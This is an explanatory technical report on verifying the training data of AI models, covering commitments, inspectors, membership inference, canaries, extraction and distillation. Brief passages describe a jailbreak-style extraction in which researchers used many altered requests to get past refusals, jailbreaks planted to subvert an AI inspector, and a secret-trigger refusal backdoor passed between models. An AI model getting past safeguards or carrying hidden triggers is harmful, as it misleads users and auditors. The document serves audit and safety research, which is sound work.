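An inspector can examine the corpus and the weights directly if the developer is confident that nothing will leak. Baker and colleagues suggest a "trusted cluster", a small computing centre that both sides help to secure. The auditor's side supplies and operates the computers, so the developer can't tamper with the tests. The developer's side controls the building and everything that leaves it. The inspector might be allowed to take out only a "pass" or "fail" result.

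Inside, the inspector could rebuild the tree from the text and compare its root with the published one. This should take less than a day for a 60 TB corpus. The inspector would then check that the initial weights were random and replay some of the training steps. If everything matched, the inspector would sign an endorsement, a short statement that links the corpus root to the hash of the final weights.

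After one inspection, other auditors could use the endorsement for any number of checks without seeing any secrets. For example, an evaluator who wanted to know whether a benchmark question was in the training set would check the inspector's signature and then ask the developer for an exclusion proof against the endorsed root.

The endorsement is only as reliable as the inspection. A partial replay can still miss a single document, and a dishonest or careless inspector could endorse a false pair. It may also be hard to find an inspector both sides accept, since the work requires expert knowledge of training and access to trade secrets that competitors would pay for.

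An AI system could do part of the inspection, and its operators could erase its memory afterwards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses AI systems that would work through sensitive data and output only a harmless result, and estimates that they could be ready in one to four years. Such a system could read far more of the corpus than a person could, and could look for paraphrases and translations that hashes miss. But it would have to resist jailbreaks (inputs designed to make a model break its rules), which a dishonest developer could plant in the corpus.

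Staff can also provide evidence. Baker and colleagues count 529 named contributors to Llama 3, any of whom might report a large undeclared dataset to a whistleblower programme or accidentally reveal something in an interview. A single document is easier to hide because one engineer could add it alone.

### Network taps

Most of the records in these schemes come from the developer, who could in principle invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place. A network tap, a device that copies or hashes the data passing between servers, gives the auditor a separate record. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the developer has to show that the numbers in a sampled step match what the tap recorded. The tap can also count the exchanges between servers, which would reveal whether the developer ran more steps than it declared.

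The most reliable version is a device that the auditor owns and installs. Developers could introduce a programmable network card with signed software sooner, but it is easier to compromise. Neither would capture traffic between GPUs inside one server. Baker and colleagues note that tapping those connections would require changing proprietary parts that carry terabytes per second.

Even between servers, the traffic is around 100 GB per second for each tap, enough to fill a 1 TB drive in 10 seconds. A tap would therefore have to store hashes or random samples rather than all the data. The software on a current Nvidia network card hashes about 10 GB per second. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want an open design that can hash at least 400 gigabits (50 GB) per second.

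Interpreting the record is also difficult. Servers mostly exchange gradients and intermediate results, which communication software can split and combine differently from one setup to another. According to Baker and colleagues, confirming from such data that a cluster ran only the declared program is an unsolved problem. Taps can also conflict with TEEs. If the chips encrypt their traffic, the tap is of little use unless the developer shares the keys with a secure device that does the analysis.

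### Choosing between the methods

A full zero-knowledge proof is already feasible for a short fine-tuning run and requires the least trust. For frontier pre-training, having an inspector replay training steps at a secured site seems closest to practical use because it needs no new cryptography.

Detecting one virology protocol in a frontier training run is much harder than detecting a large undeclared dataset. Only a full zero-knowledge proof, a trusted execution environment (TEE) or a complete replay of the training covers every document. A full proof is far too slow, the developer may be able to break into a TEE, and a complete replay takes at least as much compute as the original training. Other methods take less compute but rely on samples, so they can miss a single document.

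| Method | What the auditor has to trust | Cost | Scale tested | What others learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof of training | the cryptography | about 1,000 times the ordinary computation for LoRA | network with 10 million parameters; LoRA steps on a 13-billion-parameter model | usually the model's architecture |
| Proof of closeness to the optimum | the cryptography | does not grow with the number of steps | convex models only | the type of model |
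| Sampled step proofs | the cryptography, the random sample and the network taps | 2–10% of training (estimate) | exact repetition only, with a 7-billion-parameter model | number of layers and approximate size |
| TEE | the chip maker, the software and physical security | about 1% for answering questions; unknown for frontier training | answering questions with Llama 2 7B | the signed result, unless someone breaks the chip |
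| Trusted inspector | the inspector and the secured site | replay, staff and a secure building | proposal | everything for the inspector, the verdict for everyone else |
| Network taps | whoever makes and installs the taps | up to one device per server, plus analysis | proposal | hashes or samples of internal traffic |

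## What the finished model can reveal about its training data

The methods for linking a corpus to a model depend on records, machines or access that the developer controls. The finished model is a separate source of evidence, because training on an item can leave a trace in the weights. An auditor who finds such a trace can challenge a developer that denies using the item. Membership inference means guessing from a model's behaviour whether an item was in its training data.

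### The basic test

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a text is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss on the duck question is 0.69 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it gives every token 0.9. The simplest membership test flags an item as likely training data when the loss falls below a threshold.

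Low loss can also mean that the text is easy to predict. Any competent model has a low loss on a standard licence agreement, whether or not it trained on that copy. One variant of the test, Min-K%, therefore averages the loss over only the least probable tokens, for example the lowest 20 percent. The idea is that an unfamiliar text usually contains at least a few words that the model predicts badly.

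A better correction compares the audited model with a reference model that did not train on the item. Suppose the virology protocol has a loss of 1.9 in the audited model and 2.4 in the reference model. Both models scored the same text, so easy wording alone cannot explain the difference. But the audited model's loss may be lower because it is better at virology in general.

The auditor also needs to know the false-positive rate, which is how often the test flags items the model never trained on. Suppose 200 of 100,000 documents were in the training data, and the test flags 3.8 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. It flags about 8 documents correctly and 998 wrongly, so less than 1 percent of the flagged documents were in the training data.

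### A controlled experiment on OLMo 2

Those detection rates come from the most careful measurement so far. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of base training for OLMo 2 1B, Ai2's open model with about a billion parameters. They took 7,814 pairs of documents, matched on source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. Ai2's original run used the same data in the same order without the insertions, which made it an almost perfect reference model.

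The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had not seen before. The researchers inserted one document from each pair into the training data, only once. Training on a document raised the probability of its tokens by about 2 percent on average, relative to its partner. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85 percent of pairs.

That average effect is clear, but it is a poor basis for judging one document. Researchers often summarise such tests by the AUC, the chance that a random training document scores higher than a random outside one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. With the ideal reference, the AUC was 0.767 and the test caught 3.8 percent of training documents, as noted above. Adjusting for the noise in each document's score raised the share caught to 8.8 percent.

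| Reference model | AUC | Matched pairs needed to detect a collection | Could an outside auditor have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, best of the tests tried | 0.566 | not reported | yes |
| Published checkpoint from before the final stage | 0.603 | 87 | only if the developer releases one |
| Same recipe and data, different order | 0.745 | 14 | only with the data and the recipe |
| Same run without the inserted documents | 0.767 | 13 | no |

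The third column instead covers whether the developer trained on a collection as a whole. With the ideal reference, 13 matched pairs gave an 80 percent chance of detecting such training at the usual 5 percent error level. That could help a publisher with thousands of articles, but the publisher would need to match each article with a comparable one that the model has certainly not seen.

The test can give a confident false positive when the suspect text and the comparison text are poorly matched. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 research papers that they had never inserted into the training data with posts from a question-and-answer site, and the test classified the papers as training data in more than 99.9 percent of trials. Most of the text they had inserted was research papers, which made the model better at predicting papers in general. This gain was larger than the extra gain from training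 on a particular paper. Similarly, a model trained on ordinary virology textbooks could appear to have been trained on the protocol.

Repetition makes detection much easier. For research papers, the share detected at a 1 percent false-positive rate rose from 6 percent after one exposure to 14 percent after two, 41 percent after four and 79 percent after eight. The last figures are rough because each group had only about 100 pairs, but they suggest that membership tests could complement replay. A developer that trains on a benchmark in ten separate steps would probably escape a sampled replay, but those ten exposures may leave a detectable trace.

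The trace fades as training continues. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of the 23,852 steps kept at most 21 percent of their peak effect by the end, which helps explain why the memorisation test is more sensitive on intermediate checkpoints than on the finished model. Later training to turn the model into a chatbot preserved 89 percent of the average effect but lowered the AUC to about 0.70. The experiment did not cover the preceding 4 trillion tokens of pre-training, where most of a corpus is used.

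*OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for these tests that also covers pre-training, reports a best AUC of 0.68 and finds curated mathematics data substantially easier to detect than any other data. Min-K% averaged an AUC of 0.66 on the benchmark, against 0.527 in the coin-flip experiment, probably because the benchmark's two groups of documents matched in quality, date and vocabulary but not in difficulty.

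### Why nobody knows the error rate for a commercial model

The coin-flip experiment could measure false positives because Ai2 had published the data and the training procedure. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that an auditor cannot do this for a closed model. To find the false-positive rate for the virology protocol, the auditor would have to train many models exactly as the developer did, but without the protocol, and count how many the test still flagged. The auditor does not know the rest of the training data or the procedure, and could not afford to train the models anyway.

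Researchers have tried several substitutes, such as running the test on texts written after the model's cutoff date, which the model cannot have seen. But newer texts mention newer events, and simple programs can often tell them from older texts without using the model. Choosing texts from just before and just after the cutoff reduces the difference, but it cannot help with older texts, and the stated cutoff may be wrong.

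Another substitute is to compare a published text with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne". A model that had never trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability, because its training data included encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan pages about him. The comparison would wrongly suggest that the developer had trained it on the novels.

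Even with a perfectly matched set of texts, an auditor with only one model can measure only the test's error rate across texts. That rate does not show how often the test would wrongly flag other models trained without the disputed text. The auditor's model might behave normally on 1,000 similar texts and strangely on the disputed one, even if it was never trained on it.

Benchmark audits have the same difficulties in practice. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three detectors on 25 models:

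- LLM Dataset Inference combines weak membership scores over a whole dataset and compares them with scores on data the model has not seen.
- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference works similarly, but a small language model writes the comparison data.
- CoDeC shows the model another example from the same dataset before each item. This normally helps with unfamiliar data, so the method treats a drop in confidence as a sign of training.

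Only 201 of 335 results were correct. LLM Dataset Inference did well under controlled conditions, with 28 of 32 results correct on samples from the Pile. But it reported that all three sizes of OLMo 2 had been trained on the practice questions of two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, although the developer had not used them. The researchers suggest that it detected a difference in difficulty or style between the practice and test questions.

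The other two detectors did worse on the Pile samples. CoDeC classified every sample as training data, so it was right exactly half the time. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference got 23 of 32 right when its text generator was trained on nearly all the available data, but only 12 with 2,000 texts per set, and a 500-question benchmark is even smaller than that.

An evaluator who plans ahead can remove the mismatch by writing 1,000 questions and holding back a random half. Random selection makes the two halves comparable, and it can also give a membership test a known error rate.

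### Canaries chosen at random

A canary is a marker that a data owner puts into a text to recognise it later. Zhang and colleagues show that a canary gives a valid test if the owner picks it at random from a list of candidates.

Suppose an evaluator writes down 1,000 random strings, picks one at random and adds it to the benchmark file. After the model's release, an auditor measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and finds that the chosen one has the fourth-lowest loss. If the model had not trained on the file, its ranking of the strings would be unrelated to the evaluator's pick, so the chosen string would have a 0.4 percent chance (4 in 1,000) of ranking fourth or better.

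In general, if the chosen canary ranks k-th among N candidates, the p-value, the probability of a rank at least that good without training, is at most

p = k/N.

The calculation requires no second model and no knowledge of the corpus. With 20 candidates, the lowest possible p-value is 5 percent, and with 1,000 it is 0.1 percent. Testers can also combine results from several canaries. If three independent canaries all rank in the top tenth, the probability of this happening by chance is at most 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent.

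The evaluator must choose the canary string at random from a list before the developer collects the data. The evaluator can prove this by publishing a timestamped commitment to the list and the chosen string. The canary must also be meaningless, so that nobody quotes it elsewhere. A hidden string in a web page's code would work.

A test with a valid p-value can still miss data that was in the training set. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the AUC for a group of artificial texts that included random tokens was only 0.645, even with the ideal reference. A dishonest developer could also delete strings that look random and keep the questions.

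An evaluator could make the marker harder to remove by writing two equally good versions of each question and publishing one, chosen by coin flip. A model that wasn't trained on the benchmark should assign a higher probability to the published version in about 250 of 500 cases. The chance of it doing so in 300 or more is about 1 in 200,000. A developer could still avoid detection by rewording every question before training.

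Many benchmarks use a simpler canary, a single fixed string that nobody would type by accident. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for discrimination by AI agents, uses a string of 28 characters drawn from a 16-symbol alphabet. The chance that it appears at a given position in random text is 16⁻²⁸, or about 2 in 10³⁴. If a model produces the string, text from the benchmark must have been in its training data or its prompt. Producing the string does not show that the model learned the answers, and a paraphrased copy of the questions would not contain it.

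### Watermarks

A watermark spreads the random choice over the whole text. The owner uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and has a language model write or rewrite the text with a slight preference for green ones. A model that trains on enough of this text picks up the same preference. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a passage contains 28 green tokens where ordinary writing would have about 9. The probability of this happening by chance is about 7 in 10¹⁴.

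Researchers have detected watermarks that covered as little as 5 percent of the training text. That share may be realistic for a small fine-tuning set, but 5 percent of a 15-trillion-token corpus is 750 billion tokens, more than any author or evaluator supplies. Watermarks also cannot help with books already in print.

### Extracting long passages

If a model reproduces a long passage that was not in its prompt, an auditor needs little statistical analysis to conclude that the passage was in its training data. Zhang and colleagues put the false-positive rate at roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. The only obvious continuation of "1 2 3 4" is "5 6 7 8", so producing it proves nothing about the training data. For a 100-word passage of a novel, even two equally plausible choices per word would allow 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, continuations, so the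 false-positive rate after a million prompts would still be only about 10⁻²⁴.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried this on four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue the text word for word. If the answer was close enough to the original, they kept asking for more without giving the model any more of the book. Two models refused at first, so they sent many altered versions of the request, with changed capitals, swapped letters and shuffled words, until one worked.

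The table shows the share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* that they recovered in their best run for each model.

| Model | Altered requests needed | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | none | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

The score joins matching pieces separated by small differences, then counts only passages with at least 100 matching words. The minimum length matters because models can complete shorter passages word for word without any matching text in their training data. If a model reproduced most of a novel, it would be very hard to explain that without the novel's text in its training data.

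Extraction works best for famous texts. The researchers mostly chose books that an earlier study had found to be heavily memorised by another model, and most of their attempts still recovered 10 percent or less of the book. They claim only that the recovered passages were in the training data, not the whole books, since a model could have learned a chapter from a website that quoted it. The auditor also has to rule out web search, because a system with web access could look up the text instead of reproducing it from training.

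Benchmark questions are short, so auditors usually show the model the first part and ask for the rest. In *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026), models shown 80 percent of each mathematics problem exactly completed 8.6 percent of the problems they could not have seen. The paper recommends showing at most 60 percent and leaving at least 15 words to complete. Showing 60 percent of the 52-word duck question leaves 21 words, compared with 10 at 80 percent.

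### Denying the evidence with a forged transcript

A developer accused of training on an item because of a membership test can try to show that data without that item could have produced the same model. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, by Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, calls this a proof of repudiation. The developer finds every batch in the training transcript that contains the disputed item. For each one, it draws 200 or so alternative batches from the rest of the data and replaces the original with the one whose gradient is closest to it. The altered transcript doesn't contain the item, and anyone who replays it gets nearly the same weights at each step.

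In tests on small image-recognition models, the researchers could produce valid proofs for at least 98.8 percent of the images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8 percent of those in CIFAR-10. The method fails for unusual items, because no combination of ordinary ones has the same effect on the weights. Random canaries are unusual by design, so it should be harder to deny training on them.

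Later work found these forgeries easier to detect than they first appeared. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, compared the error in the weights from a forged batch with the error from honestly replaying a step. When the forger replaced a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times as large as the honest one in the two more precise number formats tested. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) reaches a compatible theoretical result, that a randomly drawn data point has a vanishingly small chance of imitating another closely enough unless someone engineers it to do so.

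The exceptions matter when checking for a single document. With bfloat16, a less precise format common in language-model training, replacing one item in a batch of 100 sometimes caused an error no larger than the noise in honest training. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, which introduced this kind of forging, also showed that larger batches make it easier. A pre-training batch can hold thousands of documents, and the virology protocol might be in only one batch, in which case the developer would have to forge only one step. The largest model that Suliman and colleagues tested had 5.7 million parameters, so nobody has measured how well this would work on frontier models.

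Setting the tolerance is also difficult. In one of their tests, an honest replay on a different kind of chip produced an error of 10⁻⁶. An auditor who had set the limit at 10⁻⁸, based on tests with a single chip, would have rejected an honest developer. Exact replay, as in OPEN-1B, avoids this problem because it allows no error. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding a different, valid batch with exactly the same gradient may be computationally infeasible.

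A dated commitment also limits forgery, because a developer that has already committed to its corpus and batch order cannot produce a new transcript after hearing the accusation. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examined earlier schemes for certifying models and found that most either did not specify when the prover learns the audit data or trusted the prover's dataset or model. Without a prior commitment, a dishonest developer can make up training data that suits the test.

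But a developer that knows the protocol is forbidden can forge the batch during training and commit to the false version from the start. Choi and colleagues proposed fixing the order of the data with a seed, which makes this harder because the developer can no longer choose which declared documents replace the protocol. Zero-knowledge proofs would hide the suspicious batches from the auditor, so *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes defences for these proofs against two known ways of choosing replacements.

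### Proving the score without showing the weights

Most membership tests need the probability the model assigns to each token, which commercial services often do not provide. The developer could instead calculate the test score itself and prove it is correct with zkLLMPoT, Liang and colleagues' method for proving a committed model's loss on a text the auditor chooses. Because the developer commits to the weights first, it cannot adjust them to hide a suspicious score.

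Generating a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model took 131 seconds, excluding some operations that were not measured. At that rate, scoring 500 benchmark questions separately would take at most about 18 hours, plus the time for the unmeasured operations. Checking each proof took less than half a second. The developer can also commit to a second model and prove the difference between the two, which would allow a test with a reference.

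The system hides the weights from the auditor, but the auditor would have to show the developer the text being tested, whether the virology protocol or the private questions. The auditor also needs evidence that the committed weights belong to the model the public uses.

*Bits Under ZK-LLM* (Yoon, Zhang and Liao, 2026) includes a proof of a Min-K% score as a case study, but it is mainly about the rounding that such proofs require. Simulating ordinary computer arithmetic exactly could make proving more than 1,200 times slower, so developers prove the score of a rounded copy of the model. In tests on nine models, some rounding methods noticeably reduced output quality. In the OLMo 2 experiment, training once on a document changed its token probabilities by only about 2 percent, so careless rounding could hide the effect.

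Even a perfect proof would show only that the developer calculated the score correctly. The auditor would still not know the false-positive rate, and without a reference, Min-K% had an AUC of 0.527 in that experiment, barely better than guessing. It would be more useful for the developer to prove the losses on a randomly chosen canary and its 999 alternatives, because the auditor could then calculate a valid p-value without seeing the weights. At 131 seconds each, the 1,000 proofs would take about a day and a half.

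### How much a result should change the auditor's mind

Strong evidence that a model was trained on a text can refute a developer's false denial. Suppose a developer gives a valid proof that a novel is absent from its committed corpus, and an auditor then extracts several chapters from the model. The proof may be correct about the committed corpus, but the text must have reached the model. The developer then has to explain whether it trained on data outside the commitment or the corpus contains copies that the matching rule missed.

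A negative result is much weaker evidence, because the model may have forgotten the item or a filter may be blocking the answer. GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, which is little evidence about whether it had memorised the second. *How Much Is Left Matters* found that models fine-tuned from heavily flagged ones could complete almost none of the questions, although their history still included the earlier training.

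The OLMo 2 figures show that a negative test result can be very weak evidence that a document was not used in training. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a developer did or did not train once on the virology protocol, and uses a test that detects 3.8 percent of documents trained on once, with a 1 percent false-positive rate. A positive result raises the probability of training from 50 to 79 percent, while a negative result lowers it only to 49 percent.

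## How an answer can mislead although every proof is valid

A developer can cheat by rewording an item before training, entering a false list in a private comparison, or adding undeclared text to a training run. It can also mislead an auditor without falsifying anything the auditor checks. In that case, the commitment, the proofs and the training record are all genuine, but either the virology protocol reached the model by a route they don't cover, or they describe a different model from the one people use.

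### Starting weights with a history

A training record doesn't show what data the starting weights were trained on, so a developer can train on undisclosed data before the recorded run begins. Choi and colleagues mention an extreme case in which the developer declares the finished weights to be the starting weights, leaving no training to check. Statistical tests of whether the starting weights are random don't prevent this kind of cheating, because they are loose enough for specially chosen weights to pass.

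When a model is trained from scratch, generating its initial weights from a published random seed ensures that they don't come from earlier training. In Liu and Sharma's protocol, the auditor also needs the initial optimiser state, because its running averages could come from such training.

Many companies start from another company's model, and some don't mention it. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, launched Composer 2, which it had built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Cursor had not disclosed this and that it came out after Kimi employees examined Composer 2. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor then said that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2. Even if Cursor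 had committed to all the data it used itself, its exclusion proofs would not have covered the data used to train Kimi K2.5.

In September 2026 the Saudi company HUMAIN announced HUMAIN M3 as a "100% Saudi Model". It had 428 billion parameters, with 23 billion active at a time, the same as China's MiniMax M3. After commenters questioned the claim, the person who had announced the model confirmed that HUMAIN had built it on MiniMax M3, according to *中国开源大模型成全球AI底座，多国‘套壳’现象凸显* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. Outsiders noticed because the names and sizes matched, but a developer who wanted to hide a model's origin could rename it and change its structure.

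An auditor of a model built on a base model would also need a record of the base model's training. If the base model's developer never committed to its corpus, an honest company can say only that the data was not in its own training set and that it doesn't know whether the base model was trained on it.

### Learning from a model that saw the item

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model. A dishonest developer could train a teacher on the private benchmark, have it write new text, remove any text that matches a benchmark question, and train the student on the rest. The benchmark is then absent from the student's corpus.

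Some things do pass through such a filter. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the basic experiment and repeat it:

1. The researchers tell a model that it loves owls, for example, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
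2. They discard any output that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists.
4. They ask the new model for its favourite animal, and compare its answers with those of a copy trained on numbers from a model without the instruction.

The copy trained on numbers generated by the owl-loving model names owls more often. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that the filter in the original experiments removed 23 to 38 percent of the number data, and the copy still picked up the preference.

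The replication confirmed the effect, but not for every preference or model. With Qwen2.5-7B and a teacher told to love Donald Trump, the student named Trump in about 78 percent of its answers, while the comparison student did so in 0.06 percent. But students whose teachers were told to love elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the comparison student did, and another model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect. Inspecting the data would not have helped an auditor, because a simple classifier could barely tell a biased teacher's numbers from ordinary ones (AUC 0.53).

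A preference can also pass from one model to another through ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model paraphrased texts unrelated to its preference, and two of the five preferences tested passed strongly to the student model.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that subliminal learning disappears when fine-tuning changes all the weights instead of a small added set. The effect also depends on the prompt. One student model named the wolf in 50.4 percent of answers when the test used the same system prompt (standing instructions) as training, but in only 12.9 percent without one. The original model's rate was 8.9 percent. Pre-training changes all the weights, so these results make it less likely that a hidden preference would survive pre-training.

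A preference is also much simpler to pass on than a set of answers or a laboratory procedure. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains the effect as the student learning a single steering vector, a fixed shift in the model's internal activity. Such a shift could make a model favour owls but could hardly contain the steps of a virology protocol.

### What passes on about benchmarks and hazardous facts

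The strongest results for benchmarks come from students that learn from more than the teacher's text. In *Data Laundering*, Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024) trained a tiny teacher on the answers to GPQA, a science test with four options per question. A student of the same design then learned from the teacher's scores for every possible answer to a separate set of medical questions. The student was never trained on GPQA, but it answered 73.94 percent of the test correctly, compared with 25.76 percent for a model trained normally on the medical questions. Much larger students, based on the language model Llama 3.2, reached at most 39.39 percent.

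Text alone passes on less. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained four students only on number lists from teachers that had learned GPQA questions, and the students' scores rose by an average of 3.17 percentage points. For one student they also tried a teacher that had not seen the test:

| Student's training text | Before | After a clean teacher | After a GPQA teacher |
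|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | 26.26% | 28.28% | 29.80% |
| Answers to general questions | 26.26% | 26.26% | 31.31% |

The test has 198 questions, and the GPQA teacher's advantage with number lists is three questions, which could easily be chance. With written answers the advantage is ten questions, which is better evidence of leakage, but most of the experiments used a single training run.

None of these experiments tested hazardous facts. The closest evidence is a second test by Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, who trained teacher models to refuse any request that contained a secret trigger. Students trained on the teachers' text refused 1.72 percent of triggered requests, no more than the original models did. Students that learned from the teachers' full probabilities refused up to 85.5 percent. Like the triggered refusal, a memorised protocol affects the output only when its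 subject comes up, so unrelated text probably would not pass it on to a student.

A model's full probabilities might carry information about training data that they were not computed on. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained a small network, the teacher, to memorise which of three random labels belonged to each point on a plane. A student network trained on the teacher's probabilities for 60 percent of the points guessed about half of the remaining labels correctly. A student trained on the bare labels got about 30 percent, no better than chance. Since the labels were random, the extra information could only have come from the teacher.

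An easier way to pass on a protocol is to have the teacher model paraphrase it. Exact matching would miss the paraphrase, so an auditor needs to know what the teacher was trained on. The developer should label generated text in the commitment with the model that produced it, and answer the auditor's question for that model's training data too. If the student was trained on the teacher's output probabilities, the training record has to include them. Replaying the training with only the text would produce different weights, which would expose the omission.

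Two gaps remain because the teacher model may belong to another company that has made no commitment, and a web crawl contains text generated by many unidentified models.

### Phases left out and data never used

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were trained on 500 billion tokens in the main phase and then on another 50 billion that contained more instructional and specialist text. A commitment to the first phase alone would cover 91 percent of the tokens but miss the part with the most specialist material. Fine-tuning is even easier to leave out, because training ten times on the 500-question benchmark takes only 500,000 tokens.

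To prevent this, the developer can publish a list of training phases, with the corpus root and the hashes of the first and last weights for each. The last weights of one phase must be the first weights of the next, and the final hash must match the released model. A missing phase would then show up as a mismatch between hashes. The developer could still hide the extra training inside a declared phase, and only a check of the training steps would reveal it.

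Reinforcement learning needs a broader definition of training data. If the program that grades the model's attempts contains the benchmark's answers, those answers influence the weights even though they never appear in the model's input. The commitment therefore has to include the grader and its reference answers as well as the tasks.

Padding is the opposite problem, where the commitment includes data that training never used. A developer might add safety examples to impress a regulator, or harmless documents to make the share of hazardous documents look smaller. If a classifier flags 3 million of 10 billion documents as hazardous, the share is 0.03 percent. Adding 10 billion unused recipes and sports reports halves it to 0.015 percent.

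The remedy is to base a "yes" on the log of data sampled during training instead of on the stored corpus. The developer then has to name the step at which the item appeared, and an inspector can replay that step. But if the document is short and the batch is large, its effect may be too small to distinguish from ordinary numerical noise in the replay. For claims about shares of the training data, the auditor should draw the random sample from the log too.

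### Late commitments and swapped models

An entry made in a public log before the model's release stops a developer from removing an item after hearing the question. However, any developer can guess that auditors will ask about dangerous viruses, so a dishonest one would leave the protocol out from the start. Only evidence from the training run protects against such omissions.

Voluntary logging may not be enough. Meiklejohn and colleagues note that publishers sign fewer than 2 percent of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, even though the site has offered a way to sign them. The Python Package Index, which distributes software, dropped signatures because few publishers used them and users could not verify many of them. A regulator or a large customer would probably have to require the log entry.

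A developer can also certify one model and offer the public another. If the weights are downloadable, anyone can hash them and compare the result with the certified hash. For an online service, the auditor could ask for an attestation from the secure hardware that runs the model. An auditor who holds the certified weights could also send the same prompts to the certified model and the online service and compare the probabilities or answers.

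These comparisons have to allow for legitimate changes to a model. Companies compress models to make them cheaper to run and update them after release, and either change produces a new hash, so each version needs its own log entry, linked to the previous one. A dishonest company could also recognise the auditor and send only the auditor's requests to the certified model, so the auditor should use ordinary customer accounts and spread the tests over time.

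### Refusals and delays

A developer that cannot prove a "no" may prefer not to answer. It could say that the question is in the wrong format, exceeds the agreed limit or would reveal a trade secret, or it could delay until the answer no longer matters.

Blinded questions make selective refusal much harder, because the developer cannot tell whether a question is about the virology protocol or an encyclopaedia article. It has to answer everything, refuse everything or refuse at random. The auditor can mix in harmless questions to show that the refusals are unjustified.

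The parties should also agree on a deadline and record when each question and answer arrived. After the deadline, the auditor could treat a missing answer as a "yes", which would also discourage a developer from losing its secret key or records to avoid answering. But a presumed "yes" penalizes silence and is not evidence about the data. An auditor could also abuse the rule by sending more questions than the developer can handle, unless the parties limit the number of questions.

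### When a true "no" says little about what the model knows

An honest answer can mislead too, because textbooks, papers and forum posts may contain the same facts as the virology protocol. A model can also learn from small fragments. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English pages.

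Making a model ignorant of a subject requires removing far more than one document. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. They built a list of suspect terms from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, or 8.42 percent of the main training data. In the second phase, a less strict version used a classifier to keep harmless documents that contained these terms. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

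The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about fairly harmless knowledge that stands in for dangerous knowledge. When each possible answer was scored separately, so that the models could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their performance in unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

The filtered models also stayed ignorant through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models protected only after training could withstand. Those 305 million tokens are still only 0.06 percent of the original training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the filter would take less than $100 of computing for someone who already had suitable text. Getting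 that text may be harder, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering had almost no effect when the information was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on scientific abstracts and gave the models the matching abstract with each one. The filtered models answered well, much like the unfiltered one. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous topics made the models less able to use the abstracts, but no combination of defenses withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied passage. Even if the protocol truly wasn't in the training data, that doesn't show what the model could do for someone who pastes it in or lets the model search for it.

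Later experiments support filtering but also show its limits. Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. With document filtering, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the compute. With token filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models.

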